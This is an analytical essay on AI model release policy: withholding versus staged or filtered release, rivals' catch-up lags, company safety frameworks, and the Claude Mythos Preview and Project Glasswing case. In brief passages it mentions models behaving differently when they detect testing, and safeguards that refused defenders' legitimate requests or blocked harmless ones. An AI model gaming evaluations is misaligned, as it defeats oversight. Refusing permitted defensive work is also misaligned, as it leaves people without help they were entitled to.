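A drug trial can make an ineffective drug look effective by chance. The usual standard accepts a 2.5 percent chance of this for each ineffective drug tested. Isakov, Lo and Montazerhodjat (2019), in *Is the FDA too conservative or too aggressive?*, calculated the standard that would minimise the total harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones for 25 of the most lethal diseases. For pancreatic cancer, which had no existing therapies, the best figure was between 23.9 and 27.8 percent, because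 dying patients have little to lose from trying a drug that may not work. For prostate cancer, which is less deadly, it was between 1.2 and 1.5 percent, so the usual standard was too lax.

The same reasoning applies to AI models. A gate that uses one error rate for every danger will probably be too strict for some and too lenient for others. In the testing example, it would be worth blocking up to 17 safe models to stop one unsafe model. If an unsafe release cost $4 billion instead of $40 billion, it would not be worth blocking even one safe model to stop it.

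Delay can also cause deaths. *Assessing the Safety and Efficacy of the FDA* (Philipson, Berndt and colleagues, 2005) studied the Prescription Drug User Fee Acts, under which drug companies pay fees that fund faster reviews. It estimated that getting drugs to patients sooner saved the equivalent of 180,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn as unsafe caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years. On these figures, the benefits of speed were at least three times the harm, even with a deliberately extreme upper limit for the harm.

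*Ethics as if Your Life Depended on It*, an article critical of slow ethics approvals, cites economist Sam Peltzman's 1973 study of the 1962 law that required companies to prove their drugs worked. Peltzman found that the law greatly slowed the arrival of new drugs without measurably improving safety.

A regulator may be too cautious because the victims of a dangerous drug it approved are visible and their families know whom to blame, while few patients know that a drug it delayed would have saved them. But outside pressure can also push a regulator to move faster. Forrest, Lodge and colleagues (2026), in *Factors influencing FDA drug approval decisions beyond clinical trial evidence*, reviewed 15 studies and found limited evidence that such pressure affects how long reviews take. In one of the studies, media coverage and wealthy patient groups were associated with faster reviews. Forrest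 and colleagues also describe the FDA's 2021 approval of aducanumab, an Alzheimer's drug, against the advice of the agency's independent committee.

In one review of studies of the FDA, two-thirds of the studies mainly measured how quickly the agency decided rather than whether its decisions were good. Outside rules on AI releases could therefore correct a company's bias but introduce a new one, and even decades of experience with drug regulation do not show how large the new bias would be.

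Drug approval is also easier in some ways than deciding whether to release an AI model. A model may detect that it is being tested and behave differently, which a drug cannot do. A drug's side effects fall mainly on the people who take it, who can weigh the risk with their doctors, whereas a cyberattack or pandemic harms people who never used the model. A bad drug usually harms patients one at a time, so its makers and regulators can notice a pattern and withdraw it. The record of drug approvals contains nothing like an AI-assisted pandemic, and a single such pandemic could outweigh all the benefits of faster releases. The finding that faster drug approval saved lives is therefore useful mainly for judging models whose worst harms are limited and visible.

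### Should catastrophic risks have fixed limits?

Some people object to using calculations of expected harm and benefit to decide about catastrophes at all. Such a calculation could let a company justify a small chance of killing millions of people by pointing to a large enough increase in sales. The people at risk have not agreed to that trade, and nobody could compensate them if they died. The company could also get the answer it wanted by choosing a slightly lower probability of catastrophe, which no one could disprove.

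Other dangerous industries use fixed limits on risk. Ziosi and colleagues cite the American rule that failures preventing an aircraft's safe flight and landing should happen no more than once in a billion flight-hours. In Britain's nuclear industry, a risk of death above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year is unacceptable. Ziosi and colleagues consider cost-benefit analysis a poor fit for safety decisions with a lot of uncertainty, partly because it doesn't handle harms that are hard to quantify well.

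In one version of a proposal by the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI development, outside assessors would cap the existential risk from each AI company at, for example, 1 percent a month. That adds up to about 11 percent over a year, more than 1,000 times the British nuclear limit, for a far worse harm. The cap looks lax compared with limits in other industries, but it would still be a large improvement if the group is right about the danger. In the group's own example, the risk of catastrophe is 75 percent over a full-speed period of about 18 months.

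One reply is that a fixed limit also trades safety against benefits, but does so implicitly. If a company gives up $10 billion to avoid adding 0.1 percentage points to the chance of a disaster, it is acting as though the disaster would cost at least $10 trillion. That may be reasonable, but someone had to choose the limit, and they could have chosen it better if they had considered the benefits it would give up.

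In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, Gan (2026) shows how uncertain that loss can be. He models a company that must keep its monthly risk below a ceiling close to the proposed 1 percent and delay development by no more than 12 months compared with full speed. Without better protection, the final AI system would carry about 57 times the allowed risk. Even if the company devoted all its computing power to safety research, he estimates it would need at least 17 months to reduce the risk enough. If that research were less than 57 percent as productive as he assumes, no policy could meet both limits.

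In one of Gan's scenarios that satisfies both, the risk of catastrophe falls from 75 to 8 percent, and customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years, including all the value from the first two. Gan does not convert the risk and the lost services into the same unit, so readers must decide whether the exchange is worthwhile. His figures come from the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements, and describe limits on development rather than release. But a company that set a fixed limit for release also could not know in advance how long it would take to make a model safe enough.

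Under a fixed limit, a small difference can also decide whether a model is released. In the testing example, 10 of the 865 models that pass are unsafe, or 1.2 percent. If the company could not release any model with more than a 1 percent chance of being unsafe, it would have to withhold even the ones that passed, giving up an average of $1.5 billion per model. If its tests caught 83 percent of unsafe models instead of 80, it could release the models that passed. The company therefore has a strong reason to improve its tests, but also to exaggerate how good they are.

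The two approaches can work together. Safety engineers use a principle called "as low as reasonably practicable", which treats some risks as too high to accept whatever the benefits, and others as low enough to ignore. An organisation must keep reducing any risk between those levels until reducing it further would take unreasonable expense or effort. An AI company could likewise refuse to release any model above a fixed level of catastrophic risk, and compare harms with benefits for models below that level.

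Weighing the harm prevented against the value lost works best for frequent harms such as fraud, where companies have records and can correct their mistakes. For an irreversible catastrophe, a limit set in advance is safer, because the estimates are poor, a mistake could be permanent, and the company has an incentive to be optimistic. The limit is safer still if someone outside the company sets it, since the company's own break-even probability may be several times too high.

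Applying a limit still requires estimates, because someone has to judge whether a model exceeds it. Companies mostly avoid making these estimates by using capability thresholds, which they can test more directly. But Ziosi and colleagues point out that a threshold based on ability alone often doesn't account for circumstances that affect the danger, such as who is likely to attack. They also found that companies often leave out a safety margin for tests that underestimate what a model can do. A company that thinks it is limiting the risk to 1 percent may therefore be accepting a much higher risk.

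## How rivals change the answer

A company that withholds a model may only delay the harm it is worried about, because a rival can release a similar one. In the formula for marginal harm, *T* is the period for which a release makes a difference, and it ends when an equivalent model becomes available elsewhere. A company that overlooks its rivals will set *T* too high and overestimate how much harm it is preventing.

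In the earlier example, a 60-day delay cost the company $0.82 billion in profit, and the disaster it feared would cost $100 billion. To break even, the delay had to make the disaster 0.8 percentage points less likely. Suppose the danger is the same on each of the 60 days and a rival releases an equivalent model on day 30. From then on, anyone who would have caused the disaster with the company's model can use the rival's instead. The delay prevents half as much harm but still costs the company $0.82 billion, so the break-even probability of disaster over the 60 days doubles to 1.6 percent.

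| When an equivalent appears | Break-even probability |
|---|---|
| Not during the delay | 0.8% |
| Day 45 | 1.1% |
| Day 30 | 1.6% |
| Day 15 | 3.3% |

A rival can weaken the company's motive for withholding much more than it weakens the case for society. From day 30, users can get the same benefits from the rival, which also earns the profit that the company loses. If the two models are perfect substitutes, the rival halves both the harm that the delay prevents and what society loses from the delay, so society's break-even probability stays at 2.5 percent. For a company that counts only its own profit and its own 5 percent share of the harm, the break-even probability rises from 16 to 33 percent.

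### How soon an equivalent appears

Open-weight models matter most here, because nobody can withdraw them. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how far they trailed the best closed models on 3 December 2026. For each open model, Raschka found the first day on which a publicly available closed model had reached the same score on an index that puts models of different dates on one scale. The best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, had a score that Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind.

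The gap was only 64 days when Moonshot published Kimi's weights on 4 November, and it grows daily until a better open model comes out. No one knows yet how long open developers will need to match the newest closed model, Claude Fable 5.2, which scored 368 to Kimi's 337.

Other measurements give somewhat longer lags. Epoch AI, a research group, found an average of four months in the first part of 2026. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) put the lag at about 4.4 months in September, based on the length of the tasks models could complete.

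Open models are further behind at hacking. Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026) reported that AISI estimated the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten months in its tests the year before. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, put it at six to seven months in October. The best open-weight model, GLM-5.3, scored 160 on Epoch AI's cybersecurity index, compared with 165 for Claude Mythos Preview. About six months after Anthropic kept Mythos Preview from general sale, anyone could download a model nearly as good by this measure. Some of the scores come from only a few tests, so the exact gap is uncertain.

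The gap between rivals with closed models is even smaller. In October, the best models from Anthropic and OpenAI tied at 169 on Epoch AI's general index, and Google's best scored 166. Epoch AI equates 8 points with about four months, which would put Google roughly six weeks behind.

All these lags are measured from when a closed model goes on sale, so they are an imperfect guide to how long rivals would take to match a withheld one. Rivals could take longer if they cannot distil the model or have not heard of it, but they could also be quicker because they may have unreleased models of their own. People who can download a model also cannot always run it. Moonshot recommends at least 64 specialised chips for Kimi K3, more than most small organisations have.

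### Which people have to wait?

A spy agency may be able to steal a model's weights or buy access through a middleman, while a hospital has to wait for a legal release. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* builds a mathematical model around this difference. It divides people into three groups:

- Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminal groups, can pursue a substitute while the model is restricted.
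- Opportunistic adversaries misuse a model mainly if it is cheap and easy to get.
- Distributed defenders are the many organisations and software maintainers who protect systems.

The paper assumes that when a model is withheld, sophisticated adversaries and defenders each find a substitute after a random time. Each group has a constant rate of success, *λ*, so its average wait is 1/*λ* years. The illustrative starting rates are 0.95 a year for adversaries, an average wait of about 1.05 years, and 0.70 a year for defenders, about 1.43 years. When adversaries have the higher rate, restriction on average gives them more time with the ability than it gives defenders, with later years counted for less.

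The next result concerns how much a release adds to what each group could otherwise do after *t* years:

*q* × e^(−*λt*)

Here *q* is how useful the model is to the group, and e^(−*λt*) is the probability that the group would still have no substitute. If the model is equally useful to everyone (*q* = 1), then with the starting values a release raises expected ability after one year by 0.39 for adversaries such as spies and by 0.50 for defenders. The increase is nearly 1 for opportunistic adversaries such as amateur criminals, who gain the most because they had almost no other way to get such a model.

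These results depend on the rates. If defenders find substitutes at a rate of 1.5 a year and adversaries at 0.2, the release adds 3.7 times as much to adversaries as to defenders. Releasing a model that is much more useful for attack than for defence can also favour adversaries, even when they find substitutes faster than defenders do.

The paper then asks when open weights are better than controlled access. In a simplified version of this comparison, open release can become better once adversaries find substitutes fast enough, and that threshold is lower when additional defenders contribute more. But amateur misuse or irreversible harm can make controlled access better however quickly adversaries find substitutes.

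A further result covers giving chosen defenders a head start before a public release. The probability that a typical defender has protection working before adversaries find a substitute and before the release is:

*μ* / (*μ* + *λ*) × (1 − e^(−(*μ* + *λ*)*τ*))

In this formula, *μ* is the rate at which defenders put protection in place, *λ* is the adversaries' rate and *τ* is the length of the head start in years. With the starting values, including a *μ* of 2.5, a one-year head start works about 70 percent of the time. With slow defenders (*μ* = 0.5) and fast adversaries (*λ* = 4), it works 11 percent of the time, and even an unlimited head start would barely raise that figure.

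The paper compares whole policies using a more detailed version with 2,048 combinations of assumptions. Open weights with safeguards come out best in 43.6 percent of them, a head start for defenders in 31.3 percent, controlled access in 18.3 percent and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8 percent. Controlled access comes out best in only 2.5 percent of cases when amateur misuse is in the lowest quarter of its range, but in 38.2 percent when it is in the highest. The speed of sophisticated adversaries makes less difference: controlled access comes out best in 25.3 percent of cases when they are slowest and 12.9 percent when they are fastest. A company should therefore pay at least as much attention to how many new attackers a release would create as to whether a foreign government already has something similar.

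The percentages depend on the paper's ranges, so they are not probabilities that a policy is right. With wider ranges, controlled access comes out best 32.3 percent of the time. Nobody has measured the rates for real adversaries or defenders. The paper's model also treats adversaries' and defenders' waiting times as independent, although a rival's open-weight release would give both groups a substitute on the same day. It does not include the option of withholding an AI model from everyone.

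Restrictions on AI models delayed defenders in the attack on Hugging Face. Its staff first tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, but the models' safeguards refused requests that contained real attack code. The staff finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves. These restrictions were safeguards on released models, and one case can't show how often such delays happen. But a defender without an open-weight substitute would have had to wait or work by hand.

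### The most optimistic developer decides

When several companies have similar models, the public gets that level of ability as soon as one of them decides a release is safe. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg called this problem the unilateralist's curse in a 2016 paper. It arises when each member of a group can take an action alone, all mean well, and each judges the action's value with some error. The action then happens if the most optimistic member thinks it worthwhile, even if everyone else thinks it harmful.

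Suppose a release would be harmful, and each developer has a 10 percent chance *p* of wrongly concluding that it would be safe. With *N* developers who make their mistakes independently, the chance that at least one releases is:

1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If each developer independently has a 10 percent chance of mistakenly releasing a dangerous model, the chance that at least one does so is 41 percent with five developers and 65 percent with ten. Real developers read the same research and use similar tests, so they tend to make the same mistakes and the increase should be smaller. But they also compete for sales, and a company that would gain a lot from being first may release a model that it considers as dangerous as its rivals do.

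Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg recommend that people in this position become less willing to act alone. They can share their evidence before deciding, follow the group's judgement, or demand stronger evidence when many others could also have acted. An AI company that learns several rivals have withheld similar models has reason to recheck its own tests. But this is weak evidence of danger, because the rivals may have commercial reasons for withholding their models.

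The unilateralist's curse is worst for open weights, because a single mistaken release is permanent. The reverse problem occurs when any one of several parties can block a release, because the most pessimistic party then decides for everyone.

### Do rivals copy restraint or exploit it?

One argument against withholding a model is that less careful companies gain the customers, revenue and influence that its developer gives up. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) similarly argues that if one developer paused development while others continued without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace, and the developer that paused would lose its ability to do safety research.

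Amodei argues that restraint can also spread, in what he calls a "Race to the Top". He defines this as showing that responsible practices are possible and using competition to make other companies adopt them, rather than building safe AI faster than others build unsafe AI. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of one of its practices to tell the companies they turned down. After a few candidates do this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He admits that the method works best for a leading company, and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field.

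That admission points to a separate argument for withholding: releases make rivals go faster. A release proves that something is possible, attracts customers and investors, and gives competitors a model to distil. The best evidence is ChatGPT. Google and Anthropic had both held back earlier chatbots, but each released one less than four months after ChatGPT appeared.

The evidence on whether rivals copy restraint is mixed. After OpenAI held back GPT-2, some groups did the same and others did not. Those that did gave up little, because they were not selling their models. When Anthropic withheld the first Claude in 2022, OpenAI ended up with the market, but there is no sign that OpenAI launched ChatGPT because Anthropic was waiting.

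Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic restricted in April 2026, is a more recent test. Epoch AI's records show that OpenAI opened GPT-5.5 to paying customers on 23 April. GPT-5.5 scored 162 on the cybersecurity index, just below Mythos Preview's 165. OpenAI had presumably planned its release long before, so the timing is poor evidence that it exploited Anthropic's caution. But the scores suggest that once GPT-5.5 was available, Anthropic's decision kept little additional hacking ability from the public. Google gave Gemini 4 Argon to partners on 30 September, two weeks before releasing it to everyone else. That resembles Anthropic's approach, but companies also give partners early access for ordinary business reasons.

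Competitors have copied written commitments more readily. Anthropic published its first safety policy based on capability thresholds in September 2023, and OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar ones within about eight months. In 2026, employees of several AI companies signed a letter asking for the ability to pace AI development. Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter* lists Amodei among the signatories, and OpenAI staff also signed. Signing a letter or publishing a policy costs far less than giving up sales, so neither proves that a rival would follow Anthropic in withholding a valuable product.

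### What company policies allow when a rival is careless

Some of these policies let a company weaken its protections if others do not match them. Under the April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, the company "may adjust" its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also keep its own safeguards stronger than the other developer's.

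The February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework recommends protections for the whole industry and says that Google's own adoption of them may depend on whether other organisations adopt similar ones.

Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar exception in a footnote. If a competitor crossed a capability threshold without equivalent safeguards, Anthropic might lower its own requirements, because it would then add little to the total risk. It would also acknowledge the overall danger and press the US government to regulate. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote the policy so that its main structure takes competitors into account. The current version, 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, separates what Anthropic plans to do regardless of others from what it recommends for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations alone.

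An appendix says when Anthropic will still delay models that could replace its entire research staff at competitive cost or dramatically speed up AI progress.

| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| It has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have such a model | Delay development and deployment until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
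| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make that argument | Match or exceed the competitors' risk reduction, and delay until it can |

The appendix contains no commitment to delay when a competitor with weak protections is close behind. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases, and it did delay training in November. If it justifies going ahead by citing the risk from other companies' models, its board and the trust that elects most of the board must both approve the risk report. The report must also compare Anthropic's protections with its competitors' and describe its efforts to get governments to act.

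Firstpost reported that the February rewrite had weakened one of Anthropic's central promises, to stop work on more advanced models if its safety measures could not keep up with their abilities. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, defended the change in an interview quoted by PC Gamer, saying unilateral commitments did not make sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The policy describes the danger of a careful developer pausing while careless ones carry on, but acknowledges that this had not yet happened.

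The defence has some merit, because a promise that a company would abandon under pressure protects nobody. But Anthropic's two commitments to delay will seldom apply. One depends on clear evidence that nobody else is close, which Anthropic will rarely have, since the best models from three companies were within a few points of each other in October. The other lapses if a single competitor with such a model cannot make a convincing safety case. As with the unilateralist's curse, the least careful developer can free everyone else from their promises. OpenAI's clause is narrower, because it applies only once a rival has actually released a model and it requires OpenAI to stay more protective than that rival. Even so, OpenAI's standard could fall with each careless release by a rival.

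### Why six weeks might delay the danger by only days

The AI Futures Project's median estimate is that Anthropic's training delay of at least six weeks will slow the arrival of dangerous AI by only 2 to 3 days, though Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher (Lifland, 2026, *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*).

Lifland's main reason is that Anthropic's staff can keep running experiments and improving their methods while the company delays one training run. The model they start training in January should therefore benefit from work they had not finished in November. Lifland expects a larger effect from restricting the use of new models in research. If, throughout the period of fastest progress, a company waited 14 days before using each new model to improve AI, the full automation of AI research would arrive about two weeks later. A wait of 60 to 90 days would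 delay it by about two months.

These figures come from a forecasting model that depends on the group's assumptions, and Lifland says those for the longer waits are highly uncertain. The group also favours much stronger action. Axios' *First look* (2026) reported in July that the group wanted to delay superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) until 2040. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China, and would therefore probably require an international agreement.

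Amodei calls the same six weeks "very substantial". *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes his explanation that leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. His claim is compatible with Lifland's, because Amodei is measuring what Anthropic gives up in the race and Lifland is measuring how much later the danger arrives. If a 42-day delay postpones the danger by 2.5 days, Anthropic delays itself by about 17 days for each day it postpones the danger. But Anthropic paused mainly to improve the security of the model's weights and the model's alignment, and Lifland's estimate does not measure how much safer the model will be as a result.

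## Releasing to some users, or releasing a limited version

A company that is unsure about a model can give it to a few users, or give everyone a version with the dangerous abilities blocked. Either choice lets through part of the harm and keeps part of the value. Suppose a partial release lets through a share *x* of the marginal harm *M* and keeps a share *y* of the value *C* that withholding would lose. It is then better than withholding by:

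*y* × *C* − *x* × *M*

The share of harm and the share of value are both 1 for a full release and 0 for a withheld model. For the invented company that considered a six-month delay, *C* was $146 million. Suppose stricter filters would halve the harm and keep 90 percent of the value, while limiting the model to vetted users would allow 5 percent of the harm and keep 20 percent of the value. The best choice then depends on how much harm a full release would cause.

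| Marginal harm of a full release | Best choice |
|---|---|
| Below $29 million | Full release |
| $29 million to $227 million | Release with stricter filters |
| $227 million to $584 million | Vetted users only |
| Above $584 million | Withhold |

The company had estimated the harm at $114 million. On that estimate, a full release is better than withholding by $32 million, and a release with stricter filters is better than withholding by $74 million. If the added chance of a pandemic were ten times higher, the harm would exceed $1 billion and even a vetted release would do more harm than good.

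### What each kind of partial release keeps

Nobody has measured these shares for a real release, so a company has to judge them roughly.

| Kind of release | Harm it lets through | Value it keeps | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vetted users only | Little, while vetting and security hold | Nearly all for those users, none for others | Someone shares or steals access, or useful people don't qualify |
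| Defenders first | Little at first, and less later if defenders have fixed their systems | Defensive value at once, the rest after a delay | Repairs take too long, or a rival releases an equivalent |
| Misuse filters | Whatever gets past the filters | Most, except for legitimate work that resembles misuse | Attackers find a jailbreak, or the filters block too much |
| Risky requests routed to a weaker model | The same, plus whatever the weaker model adds | Slightly more than with outright refusals | The same, and users may not know which model answered |
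| Staged expansion | More at each stage | More at each stage | Harm appears too late to stop the next stage |

Companies can combine these methods, and in 2026 Anthropic used all of them on its Mythos models.

### Why Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview

The public learned of the model through an accidental leak, which Fortune reported in March 2026. A badly configured publishing system had exposed a draft blog post. Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled* quotes the draft's warning about models that would exploit software flaws in ways that "far outpace the efforts of defenders".

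By then Anthropic's staff were already using the model, having started on 24 February, six weeks before the public announcement. Early signs during training had worried the company enough that, for the first time, it spent 24 hours reviewing a model's alignment before letting staff use it widely. It wanted some assurance that the model would not damage its internal systems.

In the system card of 7 April, Anthropic said it would not make Mythos Preview generally available, largely because of the model's hacking ability. In tests, the model had found and exploited previously unknown flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help. Because this ability could help defenders repair software as well as help attackers break in, Anthropic gave the model to a small number of partners, under terms that limited them to cybersecurity work.

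According to a footnote, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy did not require this decision. The company had concluded that catastrophic risks remained low. It thought the risk from new kinds of chemical and biological weapons would stay low even after a general release, though it was quite uncertain about this. Anthropic was therefore more cautious than its policy required, but the policy did not cover the danger that worried the company most, and outsiders had no stated condition for checking the decision or its later reversal.

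### Project Glasswing

Anthropic called its defender-first release Project Glasswing. The launch partners were the cloud providers Amazon, Google and Microsoft, the hardware makers Apple, Nvidia and Broadcom, the networking and security firms Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain important software also got access. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups (*Project Glasswing*, 2026). Once the credits ran out, partners would pay $25 per million tokens (fragments of words) sent to the model and $125 per million it produced.

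The model found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. The flaw let an attacker crash any machine running OpenBSD by connecting to it. The model also found a 16-year-old flaw in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting the problem.

Anthropic's May update on *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the company and about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity flaws. Mozilla found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with the older Claude Opus 4.6. The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them serious.

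Mozilla and Cloudflare could repair their own code, but progress was much slower in open-source projects, where volunteers often do the repairs. Anthropic had scanned more than 1,000 such projects, and by the model's estimate, they contained 6,202 serious flaws. Security firms and Anthropic's staff checked 1,752 of these, confirmed that 1,587 were real, and rated 1,094 of those as serious. Anthropic had reported 530 serious flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had fixed 75.

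That is 14 percent, but the eventual benefit is probably greater, because most maintainers were still early in the customary 90 days before a flaw becomes public, and some fix flaws without announcing it. But others told Anthropic they were overloaded and asked it to slow down. A head start helps only if people use it to repair their systems, and by this point they were finding flaws much faster than they could fix them.

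On 2 June, Anthropic offered access to about 150 more organisations in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Each had to meet Anthropic's security requirements first.

### What changed by June

A week later, on 9 June, Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Claude Fable 5 had filters and was available to everyone. Claude Mythos 5 was the same model with the cybersecurity filters lifted, and only Glasswing partners could use it at first. Anthropic also planned to let some biologists use a version without the biology and chemistry filters but with the cybersecurity filters. Each vetted group would get only the dangerous abilities its work required.

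Fable 5's filters were smaller AI systems that checked each request. When they detected one about hacking, biology, chemistry or distillation, they passed it to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8 and told the user. Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5 percent of sessions. If that is right, the public version kept nearly all of the model's value for most customers.

Anthropic said it made the change because its safeguards had improved. Dianne Na Penn, a head of product at Anthropic, told Nolan that the company felt more confident in them. Anthropic had doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the problem in the month before launch, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Outside testers had still found no jailbreak that unlocked a whole class of harmful abilities, although the UK AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a brief test.

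On 22 May, however, Anthropic said that no company had safeguards strong enough for such a model. A week before the launch, it said in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that it had "yet to develop" them. Anthropic probably did not do all the remaining work in those seven days.

A better explanation is that Anthropic stopped waiting for precise filters. On 2 June, it had said the challenge was to make safeguards both strong and precise. The safeguards it launched were strong, but they blocked many harmless requests and were, by its own account, "still stricter than would be ideal". Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) says that waiting for better filters would have delayed the model by weeks or months. Anthropic accepted a model that was less useful for biology and security so that people could use it for other work sooner.

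By the launch, defenders had also had nine weeks with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had been on public sale for almost seven of those weeks. Anthropic expected many other companies to have comparable models within 6 to 12 months. Just over a week before the launch, it had also filed confidentially to sell shares, which gave it a reason to want a successful product. These facts don't prove that the safeguards were a pretext, but it is hard for outsiders to judge that if a company sets no release conditions in advance.

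Anthropic kept widening access for defenders. ThaiCERT's *Anthropic Expands Access to Mythos 5 AI Model to Strengthen Cyber Defense* (2026) describes a $35 million fund of usage credits that Anthropic created in August for open-source repairs. Vetted users can now get Mythos 5.2 for $8 and $40 per million tokens, less than a third of Mythos Preview's price, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*.

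### Marketing, scarce chips and favoured partners

Sceptics think Anthropic had reasons other than safety for restricting Mythos Preview, and some suspect the warnings were advertising. Stratechery's *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, an essay by a business analyst, sympathises with this view and points out that a version of the supposedly too-dangerous model was on sale two months later. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, complained of "purposely vague language that obscures evidence", according to *Anthropic's Mythos and the PR battle over AI risk*.

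Evidence since April makes it unlikely that Anthropic made up the model's abilities. Mozilla fixed real flaws, and the UK AI Security Institute found that Mythos Preview was the first model to complete the institute's simulated attacks. For flaws not yet fixed, Anthropic published cryptographic hashes, digital fingerprints that let it prove later what it knew in April.

The sceptics have a better case when they doubt that a general release would have done much harm. OpenAI put GPT-5.5 on general sale 16 days after the Mythos announcement, and it scored nearly as high as Mythos on hacking tests. Either the added danger was smaller than Anthropic feared or OpenAI's safeguards contained it. In both cases, Anthropic might have been able to release Mythos generally, with filters from the start.

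Some also suspect that Anthropic did not have enough chips to serve Mythos Preview to everyone. It charged partners five times as much for the model as it charged customers for Opus 4.8, which suggests that Mythos Preview was expensive to run. Anthropic released Fable 5 at less than half of Mythos Preview's price, but still planned to remove it from ordinary subscriptions after two weeks unless it had spare capacity.

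But a company short of chips can ration a model by raising its price instead of refusing to sell it. Anthropic was also giving away up to $100 million worth of use. The shortage probably made it cheaper to limit the release, because chips not running Mythos could serve paying customers of other models (the term *w* in the cost formula). Anthropic may still have been concerned about safety.

The remaining complaint is about the choice of partners. Amazon, Google and Microsoft all sell Anthropic's models through their cloud services, and JPMorganChase was the only bank on the launch list. These companies could fix their products months before smaller competitors could. But billions of people depend on their software, so a few repairs could protect many users. The terms also prevented partners from using the model for other business.

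The June expansion reached hospitals and utilities. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026) cites a report that NATO and the European Union's cybersecurity agency also got access. Anthropic declined to name the new participants, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), so outsiders cannot check whether it chose the organisations whose failure would do the most damage.

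### A mathematical case for letting defenders go first

Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, use game theory to work out when a head start for defenders is better than releasing a model to everyone or to nobody. Their game is a Stackelberg game, in which one player commits to a choice and the others respond to it. It goes as follows:

1. The AI company moves first. It can release the new model to everyone, give it to defenders *W* rounds before attackers, or withhold it from both. A round is one week, and the game lasts 48 rounds.
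2. This choice determines whether each side has the new model or the previous one in any given round.
3. A defender and an attacker then race over the same software flaws. Each takes one action per round, which succeeds with a probability that depends on its model.
4. The defender has to find a flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it. Users then take nine more weeks to install it everywhere.
5. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit (code that takes advantage of it). Once a patch is out, the attacker can also study the patch to discover what it repairs.
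6. Each use of a working exploit does damage in proportion to the share of systems that are still unpatched.

The company works out how the race would go under each policy and chooses the one with the highest payoff:

*U* = *u* − *c* × *ℓ*

- *u* is the defender's welfare, a negative number made up of the expected damage and a small cost for each action the defender takes.
- *c* is what the company loses for each round of delay. Landolt and colleagues set it at 0.05, where one use of an exploit on completely unpatched systems does damage of 1.
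- *ℓ* is the number of rounds for which attackers lack the model. It is 0 for a public release, *W* for a head start and 48 if the company withholds the model from both sides.

The attacker's shorter list of tasks explains the main result. An action with success probability *κ* takes 1/*κ* rounds on average. With Mythos Preview, the paper's estimates are 0.31 for finding a flaw, 0.26 for writing an exploit, 0.31 for writing a patch and 0.37 for testing it. All four are lower for Claude Opus 4.6. Adding up the waits for a single flaw, plus one round for shipping the patch, gives these averages:

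| Who has Mythos Preview | Defender ships a patch | Attacker has an exploit |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 10.2 weeks | 7.1 weeks |
| Nobody (both have Opus 4.6) | 13.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |
| Defenders only | 10.2 weeks | 11.7 weeks |

The defender gets ahead of the attacker only when it has the better model, so the gap between the two sides' abilities matters more than how capable the model is. When Landolt and colleagues gave both sides the same model and moved from GPT-4o up to Mythos Preview, attacks rose from 0.27 to 0.34 per round, while the defender's welfare barely changed.

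They then solved the game for four successive upgrades, drawing the success probabilities at random 150 times for each. Giving defenders a head start was the best policy in 80 to 95 percent of draws, depending on the upgrade. The share was highest for the upgrade from Opus 4.6 to Mythos Preview, where the median head start was 12 rounds, or 84 days. With two flaws to fix instead of one, the best head start was 24 rounds, which improved the defender's welfare by 3.48 at a delay cost of 1.2.

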